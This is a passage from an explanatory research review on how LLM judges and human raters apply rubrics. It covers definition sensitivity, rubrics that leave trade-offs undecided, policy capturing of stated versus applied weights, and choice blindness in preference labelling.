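| Terrorism | 41.1% (13.8%) | 22.1% (10.9%) | 38.8% (13.9%) |
| Hate speech | 3.4% (1.6%) | 5.0% (2.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9% (7.6%) | 30.4% (11.8%) | 21.0% (11.8%) |
| Fake news | 17.2% (9.7%) | 14.3% (4.9%) | 61.0% (22.2%) |

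Definition sensitivity was 1.8 to 7.0 times the floor in every case, but the size of each figure is harder to interpret. The researchers deliberately included borderline texts about protests and assassinations, and reused the assassination texts for terrorism, so a random sample would probably show less sensitivity for these three concepts. For hate speech, no definition led any model to include more than 3.3 percent of the texts, so few labels could have changed, and the low sensitivity doesn't show that the models ignored the definitions.

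Sonnet's 61 percent for fake news is an artefact. Sonnet received the texts in batches of up to 50 and tended to give a whole batch the same label. When it labelled one batch again with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed.

A changed label also isn't necessarily correct. Better evidence that the models followed the definitions comes from the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States and tightened its definition between 2021 and 2024. Under the newer definition, Gemma excluded 264 texts that it had included under the older one, and made the opposite change for only 10. The other two models showed the same pattern. But the models were sometimes inconsistent. Two definitions of assassination differed only in whether they required a death, so any killing that met the stricter definition also met the looser one. Of the texts that the models included under the stricter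 definition, they failed to include 4.5 to 9.6 percent under the looser one.

### Giving a word the wrong definition

All of those definitions were reasonable accounts of the word. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, used a harder test by reassigning definitions among labels. If "rally" gets the definition of a march and "march" gets some other definition, a model that follows the definitions should label a report of a march as "rally", while a model that relies on the usual meanings will label it "march".

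They tested a small model, Mistral-7B, with ten such rearrangements on three sets of political texts:

| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Gave no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 32% | 1% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 65% | 1% |
| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 58% | 9% |

The model kept the original label more often than it followed the new definition, though on two of the sets it mostly did neither. A much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, also favoured the original labels on all three sets in a smaller test.

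Training the models on human-labelled examples made them more accurate under the normal definitions, but it didn't teach them to follow new ones. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on each set of texts and repeated the test. In all six cases, the models kept the original label more often than before, by 5 to 29 percentage points. The rate at which they followed the new definitions rose reliably in only one case, by 2 points.

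Labelled examples in the prompt also had a strong influence. When the definitions had new labels but the examples still had the old ones, Mistral scored 0.22 out of 1 for matching the new definitions on the protest texts. Relabelling the examples to match raised the score to 0.57. When definitions and examples agreed, as in ordinary use, adding labelled examples similar to the text being classified also improved accuracy considerably on the texts about violence and the manifestos. Copying the most common label among those examples, without a language model, achieved 74 to 93 percent of Mistral's improvement. A model can therefore become more accurate without applying the written definitions any better.

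In an earlier study of older models, *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) conclude both that models generally prioritize the definitions in the prompt and that they often fall back on what they learned in training. In one test, models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the researchers shuffled the definitions of the three answers. Shuffling lowered GPT-4's accuracy score only from 0.83 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

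If those scores compare GPT-4's answers with the original labels, as the set-up implies, 0.74 is strong evidence that GPT-4 mostly ignored the shuffled definitions. Three definitions can be shuffled in five ways. Three of these swap two definitions and leave one in place, so a model that followed the definitions perfectly would match the original label on a third of the items and score 0. The other two move all three definitions, so the model would never match the original label and would score −0.5. Its average score would therefore be about −0.2.

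On a task about mental health posts, shuffling the definitions cut GPT-4's score from 0.35 to 0.17, so the definitions seem to have mattered more there. When the definitions for the sentence task were plainly false, GPT-4 declined to answer because they conflicted, while the three smaller models answered anyway.

### The concept a model already has

Models learn a concept of toxicity before a developer gives them a definition. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured how closely that concept matches the definition behind a data set. They asked nine models questions such as what makes content toxic, then used other language models to measure how similar in meaning each answer was to that definition. Across 54 combinations of model and data set, models whose answers were closer to the definition tended to label content more accurately. The correlation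 was 0.41 after allowing for differences in difficulty between data sets, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.62. Models that could reproduce more of a data set's text from memory were no more accurate.

Adding the right definition to the prompt raised average accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. Definitions, examples and automatically improved prompts together corrected 34.8 percent of the errors that models made when given only the name of the task, and 20.8 percent of the errors made with more than 90 percent confidence. Some of these errors may be defensible, since the data sets' labels are human judgements about a contested concept.

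Wrong definitions still changed how many comments the models flagged. Narrow definitions, such as those requiring an attack on someone's race or religion, made models flag too few comments by 7 to 12 percentage points, while the two broadest made them flag 9 to 13 points too many. Average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 percent throughout, so developers can't use it to detect that they have supplied the wrong definition. This isn't really a flaw in the model, because it can accurately report high confidence that a comment fits the definition it received without any information about whether the developer meant to use that definition.

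One wrong definition gave slightly higher accuracy than the right ones, 82.6 percent compared with 82.0. The people who labelled the data may have applied a standard closer to the wrong definition than to their own stated one.

### Does the prompt or the prior win?

All four studies found that definitions in the prompt influence models' verdicts somewhat, and none found that they fully control them. But Mamaev and colleagues say their results suggest that models apply the definition they receive, whereas Mishra and colleagues find that models rarely follow reassigned definitions.

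The two studies changed definitions in different ways. Excluding strikes from "protest" narrows a familiar concept, while calling a march a "rally" requires the model to set aside the word's usual meaning. Models may well find the first kind of change easier. Most rubrics need only that kind, since a developer might narrow "helpful" but is unlikely to redefine it as "brief".

The studies also used different models. Gemma 4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are much newer than Mistral-7B, and newer models may follow instructions better. None of these studies gave both tests to the same models, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the task and how much from the model.

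The results of Casanova and colleagues suggest that a definition may change how many items a model flags more easily than it changes which ones. With a narrow definition of hate speech, one model, Mistral Small, corrected 73.7 percent of its errors but got 21.0 percent of its previously correct answers wrong. This would happen if the definition mainly raised the model's threshold for flagging, so that it stopped flagging both false alarms and real cases. A developer who checks only the total number of flags could wrongly conclude that the model had learned the new criteria.

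### Rubrics that don't determine a winner

Even a judge that follows its rubric perfectly may find that the rubric doesn't settle the answer. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a user who asks how to get to campus. Reply A describes two options and mentions the cost, while reply B recommends one option in a few words. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria but doesn't fix their weights. Here are two weightings that it allows:

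| Criterion | Reply A | Reply B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A beats B by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting and loses by the same margin under the second, so people who agree on every pass and fail can still disagree about the winner.

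The general method is to consider every weighting that the rubric allows, which Pan and colleagues call the admissible weightings. For each criterion k, let x_k be 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if they are equal. If w_k is the weight of that criterion, then

A's lead = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_nx_n

The interval of utility differences runs from A's lowest lead over B to its highest under the admissible weightings. The rubric supports A if the whole interval is above zero, B if it is all below zero, and neither otherwise. In the campus example, the interval runs from −0.40 to 0.40, so the rubric supports neither.

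A rubric can settle many cases without fixing exact weights. Suppose it has four criteria and gives each a weight between 0.2 and 0.4. If A wins on three criteria and B on one, A's lead is at least 3 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2, so A wins with any weights in that range. If A wins on two, B wins on one and they tie on the fourth, A's lead could be as low as 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, so the rubric doesn't support a clear winner.

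If a rubric specifies only that every criterion counts for something, it justifies choosing one reply over another only when the chosen reply is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This is called Pareto dominance.

### Silent value completion

Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for a verdict that names a winner without stating the extra premise it needs, such as that cost matters more than brevity. The term describes only the verdict, not the judge's intent.

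TradeoffBench is a benchmark built to measure this. Judges compare two replies to a simple question, such as which of two numbers is larger, on correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the main test, the judges saw only a list of which reply won on each criterion, so they couldn't misread the replies. Their instructions were to pick a winner only when one reply dominated the other, and to answer "underdetermined" when each reply won on at least one criterion. The instructions explicitly banned weights and majority votes.

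Six open-weight judges that answered without reasoning step by step got all 2,566 cases of dominance and all 289 ties right. But they chose a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the judge.

To find out why the judges made these choices, Pan and colleagues swapped the order of the replies. In 577 cases, a judge chose the same reply both times, and it was always the one that won on more criteria, which fits the majority rule that the prompt had banned. Many of the other choices had nothing to do with values. GLM-4-9B, the judge with the most unsupported winners, chose the reply in the same position both times on 766 of the conflicts.

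Reasoning almost eliminated violations of the rule when it was explicit. Three open models with reasoning enabled broke it in only 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts. But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When the frontier model GPT-6.1-sol read 200 conflicting pairs of actual replies in both orders, without instructions about trade-offs, it picked a winner in 176 of 400 judgements. In 119 of those 176 (29.8 percent of the 400), it never stated the premise its choice depended on. With an explicit rule, it never picked a winner in the same conflicts. The two prompts also asked for different answer formats, which may account for part of the difference.

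A judge can reasonably pick a winner, because somebody who asks which of two replies is better usually wants an answer and expects the judge to weigh the criteria sensibly. The 119 verdicts are a problem because readers couldn't tell from them that another reasonable weighting might have reversed the result. To find a judge's weights, a tester has to estimate them from its choices.

An explicit rule for combining criteria doesn't ensure that a judge will agree with people, because the judge may score the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues used 23 pairs of replies from the MultiPref data set. Four people had agreed that neither reply in each pair won on everything. Under the explicit rule, GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner in 16 of 45 valid answers. It had followed the rule each time, because one reply dominated the other on the model's own scores for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

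People, too, can share a list of criteria and a rule for combining them and still often disagree about which reply is better. Across 2,707 comparisons, Pan and colleagues applied the dominance rule to each person's own scores for the three criteria, and the result contradicted that person's overall preference only 0.6 percent of the time. When they used the average of the other three people's scores instead, the rate was 28.8 percent. The 0.6 percent figure may be too low because of the halo effect, in which a person's overall preference influences their scores on each criterion.

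### Conventions that only the raters know

Raters may also apply conventions that aren't in the rubric. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for signs of this in nine sets of human-rated items. They compared the human ratings with those of JEV, three LLM judges and the Decider, another model that returns only probabilities. On all seven sets that mainly used ordered levels, such as 1 to 5, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings.

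The largest gap was in essays by learners of English in grades 8 to 12. The rubric described level 3 for grammar as "Some errors in grammar and usage." JEV and the three LLM judges matched the human label on 0.4 to 19.0 percent of essays, while two trained raters matched each other on 50.4 percent. On average, the judges scored one to two levels below the human label. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters had learned in training how many errors to expect from learners of that age. The judges had only the written descriptions and a note that level 5 meant "native-like facility", which may have led them to use a different comparison class, essays by native speakers.

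The same judges did much better on cohesion, where the descriptions mention things a reader can look for, such as transitional words. They matched the human-assigned level on 36 to 45 percent of essays, compared with 45 percent for a trained rater.

The judges also rated two collections of chatbot conversations for interest on the same three-level scale. Their scores were 0.7 to 1.0 levels below people's in one collection and at most 0.3 levels below in the other. Adding a level to every score raised the judges' accuracy in the first collection from at most 27 percent to at least 70 percent, but made them less accurate in the second. A fixed correction for a judge's severity therefore wouldn't work across both collections, even though the criterion was worded identically. People may have judged how interesting each reply was compared with others in its collection.

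Some possible conventions look more like habits for handling odd cases. One criterion was whether a reply made good use of a given fact. The raters marked it as met in all 18 cases where there was no fact. JEV marked it as unmet in 16 of those cases, which seems to be the more literal reading.

Rao and Callison-Burch acknowledge that this explanation is exploratory. They inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and didn't test them by adding them to the rubric. The judges also read rewritten rubrics, which the researchers compared with the raters' own instructions only for the essays, so some of the conventions may have been written down elsewhere. The Decider doesn't fit the explanation. It read the same descriptions as the other judges, but with one way of asking the question, it matched the human level on 51.0 percent of the essay ratings, almost the same as a trained rater's 51.4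 percent. It might have learned similar conventions from its training data, but nobody has shown this.

Rao and Callison-Burch propose several ways to test the account. One is to give the judges example essays for each level and see whether their scores rise. Another is to give the written descriptions to people without the raters' training. If those people also scored too low, the missing conventions would be a likely cause, and if they didn't, the judges' own training would be a more likely one.

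### Would tighter rubrics solve the problem?

The rubrics may have been too loose. Developers could define each level precisely, state the weights and give rules for odd cases. This precision has drawbacks, but it would help in many of the examples above. On TradeoffBench, for instance, an explicit rule stopped GPT-6.1-sol from choosing unsupported winners.

A precise rule may require facts that the rater doesn't have. If a protest must have at least 50 people, a news report that gives no crowd size can't be classified. Mamaev and colleagues report that Gemma labelled 63.2 percent of texts indeterminate under the protest definition that included the fewest texts. A researcher who needs a yes or no for each text must then decide what to do with the indeterminate ones, and that decision can affect the results more than the definition does.

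Stating the weights gives more verdicts, but the extra verdicts can be less accurate. Pan and colleagues applied the limits of 0.2 to 0.4 to 30,425 human comparisons of chatbots from the HUMAINE data set. The limits settled 756 cases that dominance had left open. Where people had a clear preference, these extra verdicts contradicted it 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for verdicts based on dominance. Many developers would accept a 3.9 percent error rate. On MultiPref, however, the extra verdicts were wrong in 16 of 106 cases (15 percent) when the researchers worked out each person's weights from up to four of their earlier choices.

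Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tighten the whole scoring procedure with a protocol called RULERS, which works in three stages:

1. A language model turns the human rubric into a checklist with descriptions of the score levels and rules about evidence. The protocol then locks this version, so that every text gets the same one.
2. The judge marks each item on the checklist as absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that the evidence meets the rules.
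3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 texts that people have already scored, converts the judge's marks into a score on the human scale.

They measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. To see how much the third stage contributed, they also applied the same kind of calibration to scores from a judge that simply read the rubric and gave a number. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the results were:

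| Texts | Direct scoring | Direct scoring with calibration | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions of structured data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

RULERS did best on all four, and calibration alone accounted for a third of the gain on the argumentative essays. Its advantage on summaries was less consistent, since calibrated direct scoring did better with only 100 human-scored examples, and another checklist method did better with two Llama models as judges.

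Removing the locked checklist, the evidence or the final adjustment to the human scale reduced average agreement on all four sets, although some drops were smaller than their margins of error. None of these variants removed the statistical model fitted to human scores, so they don't show what the checklist could achieve on its own.

The human scores can reflect conventions that the rubric leaves out. If raters expect a certain number of errors from a fifteen-year-old learner, the third stage can learn to raise the judge's grammar scores without anyone writing that expectation down. This is useful, but RULERS is then partly working around an incomplete rubric instead of completing it. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a vague rubric can produce a vague checklist, and that the protocol depends on the quality of the human scores.

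RULERS was also fairly stable when Hong and colleagues reordered or paraphrased the rubric, which is like having a low paraphrase floor. They didn't test definition sensitivity, which would have meant replacing the rubric with a competing one and checking whether the scores changed to match. The third stage fits the final scores to the way people scored under the old rubric, so it could interfere with such a change, much as labelled examples did in the tests by Mishra and colleagues. A developer who changes the rubric would therefore need new human scores as well.

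## Working out a rater's criteria from its choices

Rewriting a rubric can show whether a rater's verdicts respond to the written standard, but it doesn't identify the standard the rater applies. Researchers often estimate that standard through policy capturing. They vary the features of a set of cases, collect one rater's verdicts, and use regression to estimate how much weight the rater gave each feature. They can then compare these estimates with the weights the rater claims to use.

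### A worked example

Suppose a reviewer says she gives correctness a weight of 50 percent, clarity 35 and brevity 15. We write eight replies to the question about compound interest, one for each combination of right or wrong, clear or muddled, and short or long. She scores them as follows:

| | Right, clear | Right, muddled | Wrong, clear | Wrong, muddled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
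| Long | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

Because each combination appears once, the regression coefficient for a feature is simply the difference between two averages. Short replies average 7.5 and long ones 3.5, so the coefficient for brevity is 4. Right answers average 6.25 and wrong ones 4.75, which gives 1.5 for correctness, and clarity also comes to 1.5. Dividing each coefficient by their total of 7 turns them into percentages:

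| | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| Applied weight | 21% | 21% | 57% |

These weights predict each of her scores to within half a point if we start at 2 and add 1.5 for a right answer, 1.5 for clarity and 4 for brevity. The regression explains 98% of the variation in her scores, so its R² is 0.98. A low R² could mean that she was inconsistent, cared about something we didn't vary, or combined the features in a way that a weighted sum can't represent.

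The percentages also depend on how much the replies in each case differ. If the long replies had been only a sentence longer than the short ones, brevity would probably have affected her scores much less. A tester therefore has to use replies that differ by realistic amounts before concluding that a reviewer has ignored her rubric.

### Doctors who weigh the same facts differently

Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, used this method with 28 general practitioners (GPs) in Ireland. Each GP read about James, an imaginary 45-year-old with long-standing back pain, and then saw 34 versions of his current state. Bar charts showed how bad his mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain were, while the rest of his history stayed the same. For each version, the GPs rated the severity of his case and his risk of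 future disability from 1 to 6.

The researchers ran a separate regression for each GP and each question. In the median regression for severity, the five features explained 80 percent of the variation in a GP's ratings. Most GPs were therefore fairly systematic, but they weighted the features differently. One put 98 percent of the weight on current pain, and another put 90 percent on mobility. The weights also changed with the question. No GP gave motivation the most weight when judging severity, but 39 percent did when judging the risk of disability.

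Doctors might judge a patient shown as a bar chart differently from one they see in person. But *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. I. Rheumatologists' opinions* reports a correlation of 0.90 between rheumatologists' assessments of "paper patients" and assessments of the equivalent real patients in person.

### Do people know their own weights?

*Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. II. Judging 'current disease activity'* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues, 1983) modelled the judgements of two rheumatologists. Three clinical variables explained over 94 percent of the variation in those judgements, but the fitted models differed markedly from the doctors' own perceptions of how they made them.

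The larger study was *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis* (Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues, 1986). In it, 89 British and Australian rheumatologists stated how much importance they attached to different clinical and laboratory measures. Their stated policies predicted only 39 percent of the variation in their judgements of patients described on paper.

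Some of that shortfall must be random error, which even a perfect description of a policy can't predict. In *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis. IV Rheumatologists' assessments of disease remain stable*, Kirwan and Currey had seven rheumatologists judge the same 50 patients, described on paper, twice, a year apart. When the rheumatologists judged the same patient twice on one occasion, the two judgements had a correlation of 0.76. If the 89 doctors were about that consistent, a perfect account of their policies would have predicted roughly 76 percent of the variation, still nearly twice what their own accounts predicted.

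The doctors also seem likely to have had a settled policy to describe. Over the year, the seven rheumatologists' judgements had a correlation of 0.70, and the judgements predicted by their fitted policies had a correlation of 0.83. Together, the studies suggest that doctors can apply much the same standard for a year without being able to describe it accurately.

Pizzo, Fosgaard and colleagues (2022) found better self-knowledge in *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making*. They asked 18 professionals and 26 students to rate the appeal of 30 possible research collaborations, each described by 16 attributes, and then to rank the attributes by importance. They report that what both groups weighed as important in their ratings was consistent with what they said was important.

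Ranking is an easier task than stating weights, because a person can put brevity third out of three without knowing whether it counts for 5 percent or 30 percent. The participants had also just spent 30 scenarios thinking about these attributes. Thirty scenarios are few for estimating 16 weights per person. Dwyer and colleagues mention a guideline of at least five cases for each feature, which would be 80.

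How the question is asked may matter for language models too. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) asks a model which of two criteria is more important, repeats this for every pair, and calculates weights from the answers. It reports that scores based on these weights match human preferences better than scores based on weights that a model assigns all at once. But a model can state weights that fit human preferences and use different ones when it judges.

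### Do LLM judges notice different things or weigh them differently?

Two judges can choose different replies because they disagree about which is clearer, or because one gives clarity more weight. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes, which they call perception and prioritization. They collected 50,013 pairs of replies from 17 public sources and showed them to 21 LLM judges, ranging in size from 0.8 billion parameters to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3).

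Each judge chose the better reply in each pair. In separate requests, it also said which reply had more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail, warmth and factual accuracy. The researchers asked every attribute question with the replies in both orders, which took 182.7 million requests, and counted an answer only if it was the same both times.

Cao and colleagues left two of the smallest models out of the main comparison because they chose whichever reply came second about 80 percent of the time. Pairs of the remaining 19 judges agreed on 91.9 percent of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and still agreed on 85.9 percent when they chose different winners. Cao and colleagues call this "hidden consensus". For example, the judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, but all 19 found plan B more specific, and all 18 that answered consistently found plan A more insightful.

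The judges disagreed in important ways that the average does not show. Among all 21 judges, pairs that chose different winners agreed on which reply was more harmful 91.5 percent of the time, but agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2 percent of the time and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0 percent of the time. They also agreed far more often on which reply was longer than on either of these two measures of correctness.

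The consensus also depends on discarding inconsistent answers. When two judges chose different winners, both had a consistent answer for only 22 percent of the attribute comparisons. The researchers didn't filter the overall choices in this way, because each judge made them in only one order. When they also used a single reading of the attributes, the judges agreed no more often on attributes (76.5 percent) than on winners (76.7 percent). The 85.9 percent figure therefore applies only to differences that both judges could detect reliably, which may be the more obvious ones.

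Another of their tests comes closer to isolating the weights. When two judges both had consistent answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on every one, they still chose different winners 14.5 percent of the time. Some of those choices might have changed if repeated, and the judges may have disagreed about attributes on which one of them had no consistent answer.

### Fitting weights to the judges

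To estimate each judge's weights, Cao and colleagues used a form of policy capturing suited to choices between two replies:

log-odds of choosing reply A = b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇

Here d₁ is 1 if the judge finds more of the first attribute in reply A, −1 if it finds more in reply B, and 0 if it has no consistent answer. The weight w₁ is positive if the judge tends to choose the reply with more of that attribute, and b accounts for any general tendency to choose A or B.

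Each judge's weights were stable, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99 when the researchers fitted them separately to two halves of the data. The mean correlation between different judges' weights was only 0.61. To check whether estimation error could explain this, the researchers simulated judges with identical weights and found a mean correlation of 0.94. They also refitted every judge's weights using the majority's answer on each attribute instead of the judge's own. The mean correlation was then 0.58, so the weights didn't differ just because the judges had answered the attribute questions differently.

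In that second analysis, Gemma 4 31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

People showed a similar pattern in a small study. Seven raters judged 23 pairs of replies, 21 of which had divided the LLM judges. On those 21, any two raters agreed on the winner 57.6 percent of the time and on the attributes 92.8 percent of the time. But the researchers chose pairs whose differences were easy to inspect, and asked about only two or three attributes for each. The raters also chose a winner first, which may have influenced their answers about attributes. The study shows that people can agree on attributes while disagreeing on the winner, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

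### Changing the weights

If judges differ mainly in their weights, a developer might correct a judge by changing only the weights. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute answers and fitted new weights to each source's labels, such as human preferences or a benchmark's preferred answers. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 percent, and all 21 judges improved.

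They compared this with putting criteria in the prompt. For each of four judges and each source, they listed the six attributes with the largest weights in the fit to the labels as a rubric. The rubric made all four judges more accurate. The smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, improved from 63.8 to 66.8 percent, but its own weights moved further from those fitted to the labels. The similarity between the two sets of weights fell from 58.9 to 54.2, where 100 is a perfect match. The other three judges' weights moved closer. A developer who sees accuracy rise after adding a rubric therefore can't assume that the judge now weighs the criteria as intended.

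Weights can produce accurate verdicts without closely matching the fitted weights. When the researchers calculated verdicts from the same six attributes and new weights, Qwen3.5-4B reached 68.6 percent accuracy even though its similarity was only 57.3. Many of the 87 attributes overlap, as "depth" and "detail level" do, so very different sets of weights can produce similar verdicts.

The right weights also depend on whose labels the judge is supposed to match. Always choosing the more verbose reply would match 79 percent of the labels in one source, Nectar, but only 27 percent in another, PPE Best-of-K.

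### Criteria in preference data

Preference training data usually doesn't show why people preferred one reply to another. Some methods try to recover the reasons. They propose possible criteria, for example by having a language model look for patterns in the choices, and then test whether those criteria predict the choices.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, started with their own criteria and examined how citations affect preferences between answers to scientific questions. Their larger data set, SciArena, had 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. Their regression controlled for each answer's length and content, the model that wrote it and the type of question.

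People slightly preferred answers with more varied sources but fewer citations. Increasing the variety of sources by one standard deviation raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while increasing the number of citations by one standard deviation lowered it by 3.5 points. In a second data set of 169 comparisons, people showed the same two preferences and also penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists.

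Four LLM judges then compared the same answers. Their instructions mentioned "appropriate use of citations" but didn't specify how many. On SciArena, all four preferred varied sources more strongly than people did, with effects of 5.2 to 7.5 points, although they couldn't open the sources. They differed over the number of citations. The same increase lowered an answer's chance of winning by 12.8 points with Skywork, a model trained as a judge, but had no significant effect with Gemma or Qwen.

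Using regression, Hou and colleagues found that Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer answers. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to the prompt to counter length bias, at least 97 percent of each judge's verdicts stayed the same.

This doesn't prove that the citations themselves affected the raters' choices, because answers with many citations may also be harder to read or differ in some other way that the regression didn't include. A tester could check by adding or removing citations while leaving the rest of an answer unchanged.

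### When the weights point the wrong way

All of these regressions assume that a rater judges a reply by adding up its merits, each with a fixed weight. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) prove that when this assumption is wrong, the fitted weights can put two criteria in the wrong order of importance, even if the rater makes no mistakes.

Here is a simple case. A reviewer gives a reply 1 if it is both correct and clear, and 0 otherwise, so the two criteria matter equally to her. She rates 100 replies:

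| | Number of replies | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 24 | 1 |
| Correct but muddled | 40 | 0 |
| Clear but wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 26 | 0 |

Suppose an analyst fits the model score = a₁ × correct + a₂ × clear. The regression chooses the weights that make the total squared error as small as possible:

24(a₁ + a₂ − 1)² + 40a₁² + 10a₂²

The error is smallest when 40a₁ = 10a₂, which gives a weight of a₁ = 0.15 on correctness and a₂ = 0.60 on clarity. Clarity seems to matter four times as much as correctness because weight on correctness adds to the error on 40 correct but muddled replies, while weight on clarity adds to the error on only 10 clear but wrong ones. With 25 replies of each kind, both weights would be one third.

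The weights would reverse her priorities if she gave 0.1 to replies that are correct but muddled and still gave 0 to those that are clear but wrong. Correctness would then matter slightly more to her, but the regression would give it a weight of 0.235 and clarity a weight of 0.54. Including a constant in the regression, as Cao and colleagues did, narrows the gap but doesn't change the order.

The reversal happens only when the model is wrong and the set of cases is unbalanced. If she had added up the two merits, the imbalance would have made the estimates less precise without biasing them.

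Kitch and Shah cite evidence that people use thresholds or other non-linear rules. In a study of how people would prioritise patients for kidney transplants, 10 of 20 participants did so. They also cite a survey of 83 biomedical papers that used linear regression, only 15 of which directly checked whether the relationship was linear.

This objection affects some of the findings in *JudgeProfile* more than others. It is risky to conclude that a particular judge gives more weight to empathy than correctness, because Cao and colleagues used existing replies, in which attributes tend to occur together, and they acknowledge that judges may not combine attributes linearly. The finding that judges differ is safer, because two judges that gave the same answers about attributes and combined them by the same rule, even a non-linear one, would get the same regression weights apart from random error.

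### Designs that reduce the risk

The best protection is to construct the cases so that every combination of features appears equally often, as in our example with eight replies. Many features produce too many combinations to include them all, but a carefully chosen subset can keep the features nearly independent. Pizzo and colleagues chose their 30 scenarios this way, although some attributes still had correlations of up to 0.45 in absolute value.

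Replies written for the test can be unnatural, since it is hard to write one that is detailed but very short. A tester who has to use existing replies can at least count how many have each combination of traits before interpreting the weights.

Even with balanced cases, a linear model can be wrong because the effect of one criterion may depend on another. The analyst should test for this by adding a term for the combination. For the reviewer who requires both correctness and clarity, a term that equals 1 only when a reply has both would fit her scores exactly, and the separate weights would fall to zero.

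Kitch and Shah propose a more flexible method, which assumes only that improving a reply on one criterion never lowers its overall score. The method combines this looser model with a linear one and uses ratings held back from the fitting to decide how closely to follow each. They tested it on simulated raters whose overall score depended only on the lower of their weighted scores for two criteria. Linear regression's average error was about 1.2 times that of their method with 50 ratings, and over 13 times with 1,000. When the simulated raters instead added up their scores for the criteria, the two methods performed about equally well.

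The flexible method doesn't produce one weight per criterion, because the value of an improvement can depend on the rest of the reply. Its assumption also fails for features such as length, where more can help up to a point and then hurt. A tester can vary such a feature over several levels to see where the scores start to fall.

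## Whether raters can say what moved their judgement

When the weights a reviewer states differ from the weights a regression infers from her verdicts, either set could be wrong. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing something that affects the verdict, then checking whether the rater names it.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes two well-known psychology experiments on whether people can explain their choices. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose between four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choices by differences that didn't exist. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, secretly swapped the faces and asked for an explanation. People noticed only 13 percent of the swaps, a failure psychologists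 call choice blindness. In the other cases, they explained in confident detail why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

The stockings experiment shows that people can be unaware of what caused a choice, and the swapped-faces experiment shows that they can also be wrong about which choice they made. Both give us reason to distrust a convincing explanation, since people can produce one for a choice they never made.

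### Secretly swapped replies

Wu adapted the experiment to preference training. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies. After half of the choices, a new page showed the selected reply and asked why it was better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the other reply, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants reported 9 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

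One participant chose a reply that explained that Lucifer's title "morning star" probably came from the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply, which wrongly stated that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this second reply's "specific and accurate information".

Nine participants described the swaps in the final questionnaire, although they hadn't objected to any at the time. Others gave reasons that fitted the reply they had really chosen. The remaining 91 percent of swaps therefore includes some that people noticed, or half noticed, but didn't object to.

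The replies may also have been hard to tell apart. Participants agreed with the data set's existing preference labels only 56.1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Either many pairs were close or the participants weren't reading carefully, and both would make a swap easier to miss. The study had 50 participants, one data set and a single author, so we can't infer from it how often a specialist would miss a swap between two clearly different replies.

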